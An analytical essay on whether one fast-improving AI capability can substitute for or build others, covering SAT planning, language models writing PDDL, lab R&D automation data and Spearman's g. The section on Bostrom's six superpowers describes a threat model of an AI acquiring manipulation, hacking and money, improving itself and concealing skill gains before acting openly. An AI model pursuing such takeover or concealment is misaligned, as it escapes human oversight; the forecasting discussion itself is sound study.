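If one capability can stand in for another, the forecast depends less on σ than on the overhead of the substitution. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* raises the question of whether a system that improves rapidly at programming would also improve in its understanding of physics and psychology, or whether that understanding would lag far behind. A simple model shows how much the answer depends on the form of the overhead.

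Suppose capability A doubles every 4 months and capability B every 24 months, both starting at 1. The faster rate has some precedent. According to Tadepalli, the length of software and research tasks that leading AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months, though task length is only a rough guide to the level of any one capability. The system can do B's work with either B or A, and the last three columns show how well A does it under different kinds of overhead.

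| Months | A | B | A at 1/100 efficiency | Square root of A | 1 + log₂(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 64 | 2 | 0.64 | 8 | 7 |
| 60 | 32,768 | 5.7 | 328 | 181 | 16 |
| 120 | 1.07 billion | 32 | 10.7 million | 32,768 | 31 |

A constant hundredfold overhead only delays the point at which A overtakes B at B's own work. That happens when 2^(t/4)/100 equals 2^(t/24), after about 32 months. From then on, the system's ability at this work doubles every 4 months. A ten-thousandfold overhead would double the wait to about 64 months, and even a billionfold one would extend it to only about 12 years.

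The same arithmetic applies in reverse to a sudden improvement. If A became a hundred times better overnight, the takeover would come 32 months sooner, but growth afterwards would be no faster. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* similarly objected to Bostrom that extra hardware and unread text bring only one-off gains, so a case for fast growth must rest on a large increase in the effort put into improvement.

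The square root describes work that requires capability in proportion to the square of its size. For example, a system that plans deliveries by comparing every delivery with every other needs four times the capability to handle twice as many. Its ability at this work doubles every 8 months, half as often as A itself but three times as often as B. A starts level with B in this model, so it goes ahead immediately. If the hundredfold overhead applied as well, A would need about 80 months to catch up. More generally, when only some root of A carries over, A stays ahead in the long run as long as the root is lower than the sixth, because A doubles six times as often as B.

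With the logarithm, A's advantage over B is temporary. In this case the overhead doubles with every step added to a plan, so each doubling of A lets the system plan just one step further. The advantage peaks after about two and a half years, when A does the work about 3.6 times as well as B. B keeps doubling slowly and overtakes A after just under ten years, even though A is by then nearly a billion times better than at the start. A forecaster who looked only at the first few years would struggle to tell this case from the square root.

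These delays scale with the example's doubling times. If every capability doubled in as many days as it now takes months, the 32 months would become 32 days. A would still have to double about eight times to overcome a hundredfold overhead, while B doubled a little more than once. For a takeoff to last only days, those eight doublings would have to happen within those days or before the takeoff began.

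Overhead also determines how fast the overall result grows when a job needs both kinds of work and σ between the two tasks is below 1. By the growth rule, the slower task then sets the long-run pace. With a constant overhead, A eventually does both tasks, and the result doubles every 4 months, as the path-of-least-resistance argument implies. The argument can therefore hold even when the tasks are complements, provided the fast capability can do all of them with a constant overhead. With the square root, the result doubles every 8 months. With the logarithm, the system ends up relying on B for B's own work, and the result doubles every 24 months, however quickly A improves.

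## Can one capability do another's work?

A fast-improving capability can speed up the others by taking over their work, as long as the overhead doesn't grow too quickly. Computer scientists have proved exact results about when one kind of problem solver can replace another. They use reductions, procedures that turn any problem of one kind into a problem of another kind, so that a solver for the second can also be used to solve the first. *Automatic SAT-compilation of planning problems* (Ernst, Millstein and Weld, 1997) describes three stages for planning, which are to translate the planning problem into logic, solve the logical problem, and translate the answer back into a plan. The program that searches for the logical solution needs no information about planning.

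### Plans from proofs

Cordell Green of the Stanford Research Institute showed early on that a theorem prover could plan. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, gives the example of a robot that has to push an object from position b to position d. One axiom places the object at b in the starting state, s₁. Two more cover the possible pushes, from b to c and from c to d. Green's program, QA3, then had to prove that some state exists in which the object is at d. Its proofs were constructive, meaning that it could prove the existence of such a state only by producing one:

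push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s₁))

Read from the inside out, this is a plan to push the object from b to c and then from c to d. QA3 also solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and wrote simple computer programs. But Green warned that users needed to think carefully about how to state a problem in logic, and that this was one of the first difficulties they met.

The method did not scale to problems of realistic size, and many researchers concluded that planning needed its own algorithms. Kautz and Selman (1996) instead blamed the kind of logic Green had used, which allows general statements about all objects and is very hard to search. They chose propositional logic, in which a formula combines simple statements that are each true or false. Finding values for these statements that make the whole formula true is called the satisfiability problem, or SAT.

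### Two blocks and two moves

Suppose block A sits on block B, and a robot has to get B on top of A in two moves. Let AB₀ mean that A is on B at the start, AB₁ after the first move, and AB₂ after the second. BA₀, BA₁ and BA₂ mean that B is on A at those times. A block that isn't on the other one is on the table. In each move the robot either takes a block down to the table or lifts one from the table onto the other. DownA₁ means that the first move takes A down, and upB₂ means that the second lifts B onto A.

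Kautz and Selman had worked out in 1992 which conditions guarantee that every solution of the formula is a valid plan. For the two blocks, those conditions and the goal come to this:

| Part of the formula | Content |
|---|---|
| Start | AB₀ is true and BA₀ is false |
| Goal | BA₂ is true |
| What each move needs and does | if downA₁, then AB₀ and not AB₁; if downB₁, then BA₀ and not BA₁; if upA₁, then not AB₀, not BA₀, and AB₁; if upB₁, then not AB₀, not BA₀, and BA₁ |
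| One move at a time | exactly one of downA₁, downB₁, upA₁ and upB₁ is true |
| Nothing else changes | if downA₁ or upA₁, then BA₁ equals BA₀; if downB₁ or upB₁, then AB₁ equals AB₀ |

The last three rows appear again for the second move, with every number raised by one. The formula has 14 variables, which allow 16,384 combinations of true and false, and exactly one combination makes the formula true. At the start A is on B, so the robot can't take B down or lift either block. Some move has to happen, so downA₁ is true, and both blocks are then on the table. Neither can come down in the second move, and lifting A would leave B on the table, contrary to the goal, so upB₂ must be true. The plan is to take A down and then lift B onto A.

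The row "Nothing else changes" is easy to forget because it is obvious to a person. Without it, the robot could take A down and put it back up, and the formula would still allow BA₂ to be true at the end, so the solver's solution would not be a plan.

Rintanen (2021), in *Planning and SAT*, proves the general result. If T(i) describes everything that one action can do at time i, the formula

start ∧ T(0) ∧ T(1) ∧ … ∧ T(t − 1) ∧ goal

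where ∧ means "and", has a solution if and only if there is a plan with t actions. If nobody knows how long the plan must be, the solver can try several lengths. When the shortest plan has seven steps, Kautz and Selman's procedure tries 2, 4 and 8, finds a plan, and then narrows it down by trying 6 and 7.

A good enough SAT solver can therefore solve any classical planning problem, meaning one where the starting point is fully known and each action has only one possible result. Richer logics extend the method to actions with uncertain results, but their formulas are harder to solve.

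### What the translation costs

The theorem guarantees that a formula exists, but the formula may be large. A move takes one block from one place to another, so n blocks allow roughly n³ different moves at each step, and giving each move its own variable takes roughly n³ variables. Kautz and Selman instead used separate variables for the block, its origin and its destination, which takes only about 3n. For 19 blocks, that is 57 variables per step instead of nearly 7,000. People had to invent this trick, and a better solver would not have found it.

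A long plan can cause a worse problem. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 30 disks take more than a billion, and the formula needs variables for every move. A purpose-made program can instead use a short rule: move all the disks above the largest out of the way, move the largest, then move the others back on top of it. The program still has to make every move, but it never has to store them all at once.

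Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that classical planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This is true even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Computer scientists believe SAT belongs to an easier class, so Rintanen concludes that presumably no translation of planning into SAT keeps the formula reasonably small in every case. In practice, most classes of planning problems have plans short enough for the translation to work. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1*, point out that nobody knows exactly how hard planning is when each action has one precondition and one effect.

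These worst-case results matter less for substitution than they might seem to, because a purpose-made planner faces the same hard problems. Translating a problem into logic adds a large overhead when the translation hides an easy method for solving it. In the blocks world, a robot can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Kautz (2006), in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, notes that plans at most twice as long as the shortest are easy to find there, although finding the shortest is hard. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, had language models write Python programs that each solve one family of planning problems. Within the same time and memory limits, these programs solved more competition problems than general planners.

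But a general solver can beat specialised ones. In Kautz and Selman's experiments, Graphplan, then one of the best planning programs, needed over seven hours for one blocks-world problem. A general SAT solver found a solution in 22 seconds, using a translation the researchers had written by hand. But by the planning competition of 2000, specialised planning programs were far ahead, and Kautz describes the SAT-based entry's performance as abysmal. His SAT-based planner then won the competition's track for finding the shortest plans in 2004.

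The 2004 planner contained no new way of translating problems. Kautz credits the comeback partly to harder competition problems and partly to better SAT solvers. He ran solvers from different years on the same type of processor, using an airport-planning problem translated into a formula with 249,738 variables and nearly 14 million clauses. Two solvers from 1997 failed, one from 2001 took about 14 minutes, and one from 2004 took 13 seconds.

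Improvements in a general solver made planning faster without any new work on planning. This illustrates the path-of-least-resistance argument on a small scale, and is evidence that one capability can stand in for another. But the evidence covers only problems that someone had already stated formally, and even on those, specialised planners had been ahead a few years earlier. The whole formula also has to be written out before the solver can start, which Kautz considered a fundamental limit because the formula for a large problem may not fit into any computer's memory.

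### Is every general computer equally capable?

A broader argument doesn't need separate translations. A person with pencil and paper can imitate any computer. If all mental work is computation, then all general-purpose computers and patient people can in principle do the same things, given enough time and memory, and differ only in speed.

Bylander's proof partly supports this. He turns each rule of a Turing machine into an action a planner can take. A perfect planner could therefore multiply numbers or play chess by planning the machine's run from start to finish, as long as the machine's memory is limited. But the translation starts from the machine's rules, so someone must already have written the chess program, and the planner is only a slow way to run it.

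A vastly faster system could make up for this slowness. It would have more trouble finding the right program by trial and error, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible programs of just 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

The argument also proves too much, because it would also apply to the computers of the 1950s, which were already general-purpose machines. With enough memory and time, they could have run a modern language model if anyone had known how to write one.

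Defenders of universality can reply that an intelligent system doesn't search blindly. Someone who has just heard the rules of noughts and crosses can work out that the centre square is valuable before playing. QA3 wrote its simple programs in a similar way, by reasoning from a description of what the program had to do. A superb prover might find much longer programs in this way, which would shrink the gap between running a program and finding it. This is a good reply for tasks with an exact description, but for other tasks the prover has no theorem to prove until someone supplies the description.

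### Language models that write problems for planners

Until recently, people had to write the formal descriptions. Language models can now write many of them from ordinary English, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system on 106 problems of four types, including the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs. The plans were 2 to 557 steps long.

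The language model received a description in English and the names of the possible actions, and had to work out what each action requires and changes. It then wrote the problem in PDDL and passed it to Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program with no language ability. If the planner failed, the model could use the error report to correct the PDDL. A second language model compared the resulting plans with the English description and reported any impossible steps. The researchers then ran the plan in a simulator that the system had not had access to.

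| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 89.6% |
| Language model plans directly (best result) | 74.5% |
| Earlier translation methods (best result) | 45.3% |

The researchers had adapted the earlier methods themselves, so the last figure may not show those methods at their best. Even so, translating the problem so that a planning program could do the searching helped only when the translation was good. A poor translation led to worse results than letting the language model plan alone.

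*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such comparisons are not like for like, since only one side has a planner to help it. The language model supplied the description and the planner did the search, so within the job as a whole they were complements rather than substitutes. The same paper found that the main difficulty is writing a description that works when a planner uses it, which takes more than correct grammar.

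Even short descriptions can be hard to translate in full. The sentence "A hundred blocks stand in one tower, in numerical order" becomes about a hundred separate facts in PDDL. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) treats this expansion as a bottleneck and tests whether language models do better if they write a short program that produces the facts.

A planning program works equally well whatever the objects are called, because it uses names only as labels. Language models that plan directly can be much more sensitive to names. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes tests in which their success rate fell to 0% on block-stacking problems with renamed vocabulary. EvoPlan's own system, which combines a language model with formal planning, solved 99.7% of the problems under their usual names but only 74.0% and 78.7% in two renamed versions. The planner made up for most of the language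 model's weakness. But Chen and colleagues found that language models that write programs for planning sometimes did better with meaningless symbols than with ordinary words.

Language models do well when the rules of the problem are already in PDDL and only the goal needs translating. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on informal goals written by video-game testers. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. Some of the failures came from ambiguous wording, and a planner can't correct these mistranslations because it would just find a plan for the wrong goal. If errors are independent, a model that is right 96% of the time would translate twenty goals in a row correctly only about 44% of the time.

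### Why writing is harder to hand over

The ring puzzle has a correct formal description, even if a language model gets it wrong at first, but most writing has no such description. A poet can state some requirements exactly, such as fourteen lines with a given metre and rhyme scheme, but a planner with a pronouncing dictionary could meet them with nonsense. Nobody has written down conditions that a text satisfies if and only if it is a good sonnet, or a convincing reply to a sceptic.

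A superb prover would also lack knowledge of the world. It can derive everything that follows from its premises, but it can't derive the year a particular bridge collapsed from the axioms of mathematics. It would also need to know its readers, such as which words a twelve-year-old understands or which objection an engineer will raise first. And it would have no test of success like the line-by-line check of a proof. A journalist who writes an obituary, for example, can only learn from the family whether it consoled them.

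How much is missing depends on the kind of writing. A fairly clear test of instructions for assembling a shelf is whether people who follow them end up with one. Computer code often comes with tests that a machine can run. In these cases a prover or planner has a clearer standard to meet than it would with a novel.

Planning with a model of the reader could in principle supply part of what is missing. The actions would be sentences, and their effects would be changes in what the reader believes. Suppose a receptionist wants to tell a patient, "It has moved to Thursday." The patient will understand this only if they know that "it" means the dental appointment. If they don't, a planner that treats this knowledge as a precondition would mention the appointment first. Some planners already reason about what people believe, and this approach seems promising for short practical messages.

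In a longer text, the effect of a sentence depends on everything before it and differs between readers. There are also 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so even a superb planner needs the guidance a fluent writer has about which sentences are worth considering. If the model of readers can provide this guidance and predict how people would respond to each draft, it already contains much of what we mean by the ability to write. The planner would then improve the text's structure and catch mistakes, but it would not have replaced the missing capability.

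Better planning can make the result worse if the planner's model is wrong. Laule and colleagues report that language models often produced plans in which the robot moves a ring from underneath another one. If a formal description doesn't rule out this move, a stronger planner will only find the impossible shortcut sooner. Similarly, if a model of readers overestimates how much they enjoy flattery, a stronger planner will write more flattering text, and its predicted success will rise while real readers lose patience. Testing drafts on people would correct the model, but each round would take as long as people need to read the drafts.

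## Can one capability be used to build the others?

A planner that writes badly might still be able to build a system that writes well. But the planner's weakness remains until the new system works, so the speed of takeoff depends on how long that system takes to build and what building it requires.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each can already do. A collective is best at work that splits into separate parts. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet, where a person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

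Bostrom's claim that the three kinds of superintelligence still have the same indirect reach depends on each kind being able to build the others. A very fast mind could fit centuries of research on intelligence into a few years and design a better thinker. The better thinker could design faster hardware. Either could copy itself and divide the work among the copies, and a large collective could do research on both speed and quality.

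Running a program on more computers is routine, so a single digital mind could quickly become a collective. It is less clear that a collective could produce a better thinker. One participant in the reading group counted significant advances in science and technology from four lists, and reported that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The participant blamed organisation, since scientists can read only a small part of what other scientists write. Others replied that earlier scientists had already solved the easy problems. A researcher on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first experiments needed little more than a sheet and a few wires, while later ones needed several layers stacked in exact positions.

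Digital minds might be able to share memories directly, which would help much more if the trouble is that scientists cannot keep up with one another than if the remaining problems are harder. The count is weak evidence, because the participant had not published it and lists of famous discoveries may leave out much of what modern science produces.

Human history is better evidence that one broad ability can build many others. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, a later post from the same reading group, a participant argued that changes in human intelligence cannot account for the huge growth in human capabilities over the last 20,000 years. People with much the same brains developed agriculture, writing and computers. So their indirect reach was far greater than their direct reach, as Bostrom's distinction implies, but they took thousands of years to achieve it.

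### Six cognitive superpowers

Bostrom lists six skills that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. They are intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He counts a skill as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined.

Intelligence amplification is special among the six superpowers because an AI can use it to develop the other five. An AI that is excellent at AI research but awkward with people could build its own social skills. It might collect recordings of negotiations, train a model on them, test the model on people and correct the model's mistakes. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI becomes the main source of its own improvement and perhaps develops every superpower it lacks before it acts openly.

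One commenter suggested that such an AI might put off learning other skills because it could lose what it has learned each time it redesigns itself. It might therefore learn only what it needs for self-improvement until its design is good enough, and learn everything else afterwards. An AI that followed this plan would stay weak at most tasks for much of the takeoff and then improve at many of them in quick succession, so forecasters who tested its social skills along the way would get little warning.

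Another commenter thought that intelligence amplification was the most important superpower but not the only one that could start a takeoff. An AI with superhuman social skills could persuade human researchers to improve it. An AI with a lot of money and ordinary social skills could hire them, and it could get the money through business or hacking. An AI skilled at technology research could also make money if it had a basic ability to operate in the economy. Ordinary human skill at strategy would be enough for all of this.

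Other participants tested the idea on an AI that is superb at trading shares and can do nothing else. One expected governments to close the stock markets before they let a single trader own that much. Another thought the AI might make billions by trading, but would have to buy and run companies to earn more, which takes skills it doesn't have. Even if it succeeded, hired people would do the research, at least at first, and they would work at human speed.

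If several superpowers can each start a takeoff, a forecaster has more routes to consider, but the routes are less independent than they look. Persuasion, money and hacking all help by getting someone to do AI research or by paying for it, so they all fail if making AI smarter turns out to be very hard even for well-funded experts.

### What building requires

The time that building takes can be included in a forecast. Suppose AI research reaches a sufficient level after T years, and the resulting system then needs bᵢ years to build capability i. If developers could instead produce that capability by working on it directly in dᵢ years, it arrives after

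min(dᵢ, T + bᵢ)

years. Here is a made-up example in which T is 2.

| Capability | Direct work | Building it with AI research | Arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 years | 3 months | 2¼ years |
| Persuasion | 10 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| Drug development | 12 years | 6 years | 8 years |

AI research lets the system have all three capabilities after 8 years instead of 12, but a forecaster who looked only at AI research would have expected takeoff to be complete soon after year 2. If AI research were ready a year earlier, the full set would arrive after 7 years. If using AI research to build the drug development capability took 11 years, direct work would finish first, so AI research would not help there.

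Much of the time spent building a capability goes into testing. Suppose an AI needs 50 rounds of practice to become persuasive, each with a day spent improving the method and a week spent trying it on people, for a total of 400 days. If the AI becomes a thousand times faster at improving the method, the process still takes about 350 days. Testing many versions at once could reduce the number of rounds, and ten rounds would take only about ten weeks. But someone also has to be able to tell which versions are better, which takes hours in chess but may take years in long-term political strategy.

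Building also uses resources, such as computing power and money, that are then unavailable for other work, and the AI needs permission or some way around it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* pointed out that books are not enough for learning military or government work, because much of the information is secret and people share it only as trust grows, and that learning might take so long that a competing project could take off first. Rules can cause delays even when everyone is in a hurry. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. The US regulator held a key meeting on its emergency use almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

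Restricting one route may just shift effort to another, as the path-of-least-resistance argument suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company limited work on its model Astra in August 2026 because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, though nobody knows whether those uses were as productive.

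### AI research as the single route

Most people who expect one capability to bring the rest are thinking of AI research. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes AI development as a collection of tasks that AI systems can gradually take over. These systems would improve the tools that produce the next systems, so progress could speed up without any single machine rewriting itself. Drexler expects the result to be a broad range of specialised AI services, including the service of developing new ones. On this view, an AI industry can produce a system for each new task when needed, so it doesn't need one that is already good at everything.

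MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total mental work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Each year, developers train leading models with about 4.5 times as much computing power as the year before. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year, and improvements made after the main training run are worth roughly another factor of three. Together, these gains are equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 30 every year. Total research effort would therefore grow much faster once AI does about as much research as people do.

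They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, because researchers can advance them by reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development would speed up less because they need slow or expensive experiments. Their argument assumes AI that can already replace human researchers in many fields. A system that is good only at AI research would first have to acquire those other research skills, so the argument does not show that AI research alone is enough.

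### Many parts or one?

The economist Robin Hanson rejected the idea of a single route in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. In his view, a mind's abilities come mostly from a large stock of knowledge and many useful methods, each improved separately and usually by a small amount. On this view, calling a system intelligent means that it does well on average across many mental tasks, and there is no central component that a developer could improve to make everything better at once. Hanson also expected AI projects to trade methods with one another, as firms do, so that progress would come from the whole economy and no single project would get far ahead.

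Yudkowsky answered that the human brain is a counterexample. Natural selection did not prepare our ancestors for law, calculus or space flight, yet their descendants learned all of them with the same kind of brain. This is strong evidence for some general ability to learn. But becoming a lawyer or an engineer still takes years of study and depends on knowledge that many others have built up, which is roughly what we would expect if Hanson is right.

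Hanson could also be right that general capability requires many parts but wrong about the pace, because a large number of parts is not much of an obstacle by itself. Reed (2026) reports in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an engineer at Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI, typically spends a week on an exercise that fixes one observed failure. If becoming good at everything took 10,000 such fixes, one engineer would need nearly 200 years. Ten thousand copies of an AI engineer could make them all within a week, provided each copy knew what to fix and could check whether the fix worked.

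Reed denies that automated researchers inside a data centre could meet that condition. He argues that AI systems get good at what they practise, and that for most jobs AI companies have nothing suitable for them to practise on. The internet contains a great deal of actual code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Learning to run a company from these would be like learning chess from commentary alone. Automated researchers could keep raising scores on tests of business skill without any way of knowing whether the new system could run a business. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. As an example, Reed cites a popular coding test where the people in charge of the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted.

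One answer to Reed is that AI could learn from far fewer examples than it needs now. He replies that this cannot help when no relevant examples exist. He is right about a few tasks, but most have some relevant examples. A newly hired manager, like an AI, has mostly read about management and has little practice, yet usually becomes competent within a few years. If AI learned as efficiently as people, it would need some real experience but perhaps not much.

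Another answer is that companies could simulate the practice. This works when the rules are known, as in board games. Reed doubts that it would work for markets, because nobody, perhaps not even the customers, knows what customers will want until they choose. He compares this to spending weeks preparing for a complicated twelve-hour board game and finding his plans useless within five minutes of meeting real opponents. More intelligence would surely improve such plans, but whether it would improve them enough probably varies by task, and Reed gives no way to measure this.

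The best reply is that an AI could be deployed with gaps in its abilities and fill them on the job, if it learned quickly enough from experience. Copies of one system could also work in thousands of businesses at once and pool what they learn, unlike human apprentices. Reed doubts that researchers could develop a way of learning that quickly without a wide range of real problems to test it on. AI companies have some real problems to test on, including their own programming and whatever their customers share with them, and the disagreement is partly about whether these are varied enough.

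Reed calls his claim about missing data partly a guess. He still expects superintelligence to arrive, either through slow and costly use of AI across the economy or after AI companies rebuild parts of the economy themselves. In terms of the formula above, he argues that bᵢ is large for most capabilities outside programming. His arguments are good reasons to doubt that bᵢ is a matter of days, but weaker reasons to think it is decades, especially since companies can start collecting experience long before AI research is fully automated.

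### How far AI had taken over AI research by autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company bases this claim on its own measurements. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

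OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for each day a person worked. The agents' success rate rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figures leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

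The same data give Hanson's view some support within AI research. OpenAI sorts the work into six phases: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. People continued to set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI also warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these measurements, because the process has many possible bottlenecks.

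Anthropic published its own figures the same month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

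Yicai's *Anthropic Publishes Data on AI R&D Automation* (Lü, 2026) repeats Anthropic's example of work that Claude leads. After a data system fails overnight, an engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, runs the system again and explains what it did. This work is useful, but the engineer has already decided what needs doing, and rerunning the system shows whether the repair worked. If the task were to build a capable negotiator, Claude would have neither a problem already defined for it nor a simple way to check the result.

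Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including messages between staff, and concedes that the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that companies have no standard method for measuring this and that AI may end up grading work by AI. Both companies' figures are self-reported, and they measure how much AI contributes to AI research, not how easily the resulting systems acquire other capabilities. They are therefore evidence about T in the formula, but provide little evidence about bᵢ, the subject of Reed's doubts.

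Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to make such checks public. METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

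## Do capabilities rise together in people and in AI systems?

Capabilities might improve together even if no system ever uses one to replace or build another, so rising together doesn't show that they are substitutes. Shops sell almost exactly as many left shoes as right shoes, but the elasticity of substitution between them is zero, because a spare left shoe is useless to someone who has lost the right one. Butter and margarine are good substitutes, and a household that buys more butter usually buys less margarine.

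Capabilities may rise together because they share a cause. If more computing power improves writing, proof and planning alike, developers have no easiest capability to single out, so the second step of the path-of-least-resistance argument does not apply. The argument's conclusion could still be true, though not because capabilities substitute for one another. A forecaster who knew how fast the shared cause was improving would not need to examine each capability.

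Capabilities may also rise together because developers are working on all of them at once. In that case, the correlation would end if developers spent their whole budget on the capability that is easiest to improve.

Improving one capability may also directly improve another, as learning Spanish helps with learning Italian. Psychologists call this transfer. It differs from substitution because the second capability itself gets better, but it would support the path-of-least-resistance argument just as well. If training a system to prove theorems also made it better at planning, effort spent on the easiest capability would improve the rest.

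To determine which of these explanations is right, a forecaster needs an experiment in which someone improves one capability and measures what happens to the others, because correlations alone are not enough.

### The general factor in people

Intelligence tests ask people to remember digits, find synonyms, assemble shapes or reason about abstract figures. People who do well on one of these tasks tend to do well on the others, even though the tasks look unrelated. Kovacs and Conway (2019) call this pattern a robust finding. The psychologist Charles Spearman described it in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, g, explains it.

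A factor is a number that analysts calculate for each person to account for as much as possible of the way test scores vary together. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* gives the loadings of 15 tests from Project Talent, a large survey of American high-school students. The loading is 0.85 for reading comprehension, 0.80 for knowledge of mathematics, and only 0.46 for picturing shapes in two dimensions.

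If g is the only thing that connects the tests, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Reading and mathematics would then correlate at 0.68, and reading and shapes at 0.39. A student ahead of 98% of others on g would on average be ahead of about 96% in reading but only about 82% on shapes. So even among people, profiles can be very uneven despite a general factor, and the students with the highest g are often not the best on any particular test.

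Researchers have long disputed whether g causes the correlations between test scores or only summarizes them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the well-established statistical regularity from the claim that one mental capacity produces it. Some psychologists have identified that capacity with processing speed or a particular brain network. Others think each test draws on many small processes, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. Another theory is that abilities help one another grow during childhood. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which then improves their reading.

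A forecaster would draw different conclusions from these theories. If g is a single capacity, anything that improved it would improve every ability, but if g is a summary of many overlapping processes, each process may have to be improved separately.

### Does the general factor weaken at high ability?

Spearman suggested in 1927 that abilities correlate less among people of high general ability, an idea now known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. He reasoned that a lack of general mental resources limits people of low ability in everything they do, while people of high ability have plenty of these resources and are limited by their more specific abilities. This resembles an elasticity of substitution below 1, where adding more of an abundant input stops helping. If he was right, a general factor would do the least to raise all abilities together at very high levels of ability, which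 is where the takeoff argument depends on it.

*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren that illustrates the effect. The researchers divided the children into high and low scorers on a test of verbal reasoning, then calculated the first principal component of their scores on seven other tests, including spelling, mechanical reasoning and clerical speed. This component is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation. It accounted for 43.6% of the variation among low scorers and 36.2% among high scorers. If every pair of tests were equally correlated, these figures would imply correlations of about 0.34 and 0.26.

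Most large reviews find the same pattern. Blum and Holling's *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (2017) combined 408 studies from a century of research and found that correlations between tests and loadings on the general factor both fall as ability rises. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a systematic review covering 264,300 people, also mostly supported the law in children and adults, and concluded that the effects were large enough to matter in practice. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), which analyzed 4,129 people who had taken German versions of the Wechsler intelligence tests, found the effect at all ages, and it was particularly large in young adults. PsyPost points out that a single IQ score therefore has a much wider margin of error for highly able people.

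The evidence is less uniform than these reviews suggest. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, only a little more than half of the studies in the 2017 meta-analysis directly confirmed the law, and the effect does not seem to be strong. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component explained more of the variation in the low-ability group at every age, but the difference was mostly too small to rule out chance. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* found that general ability predicted mathematical skill better among less able pupils in one edition of a test battery, but not in the next.

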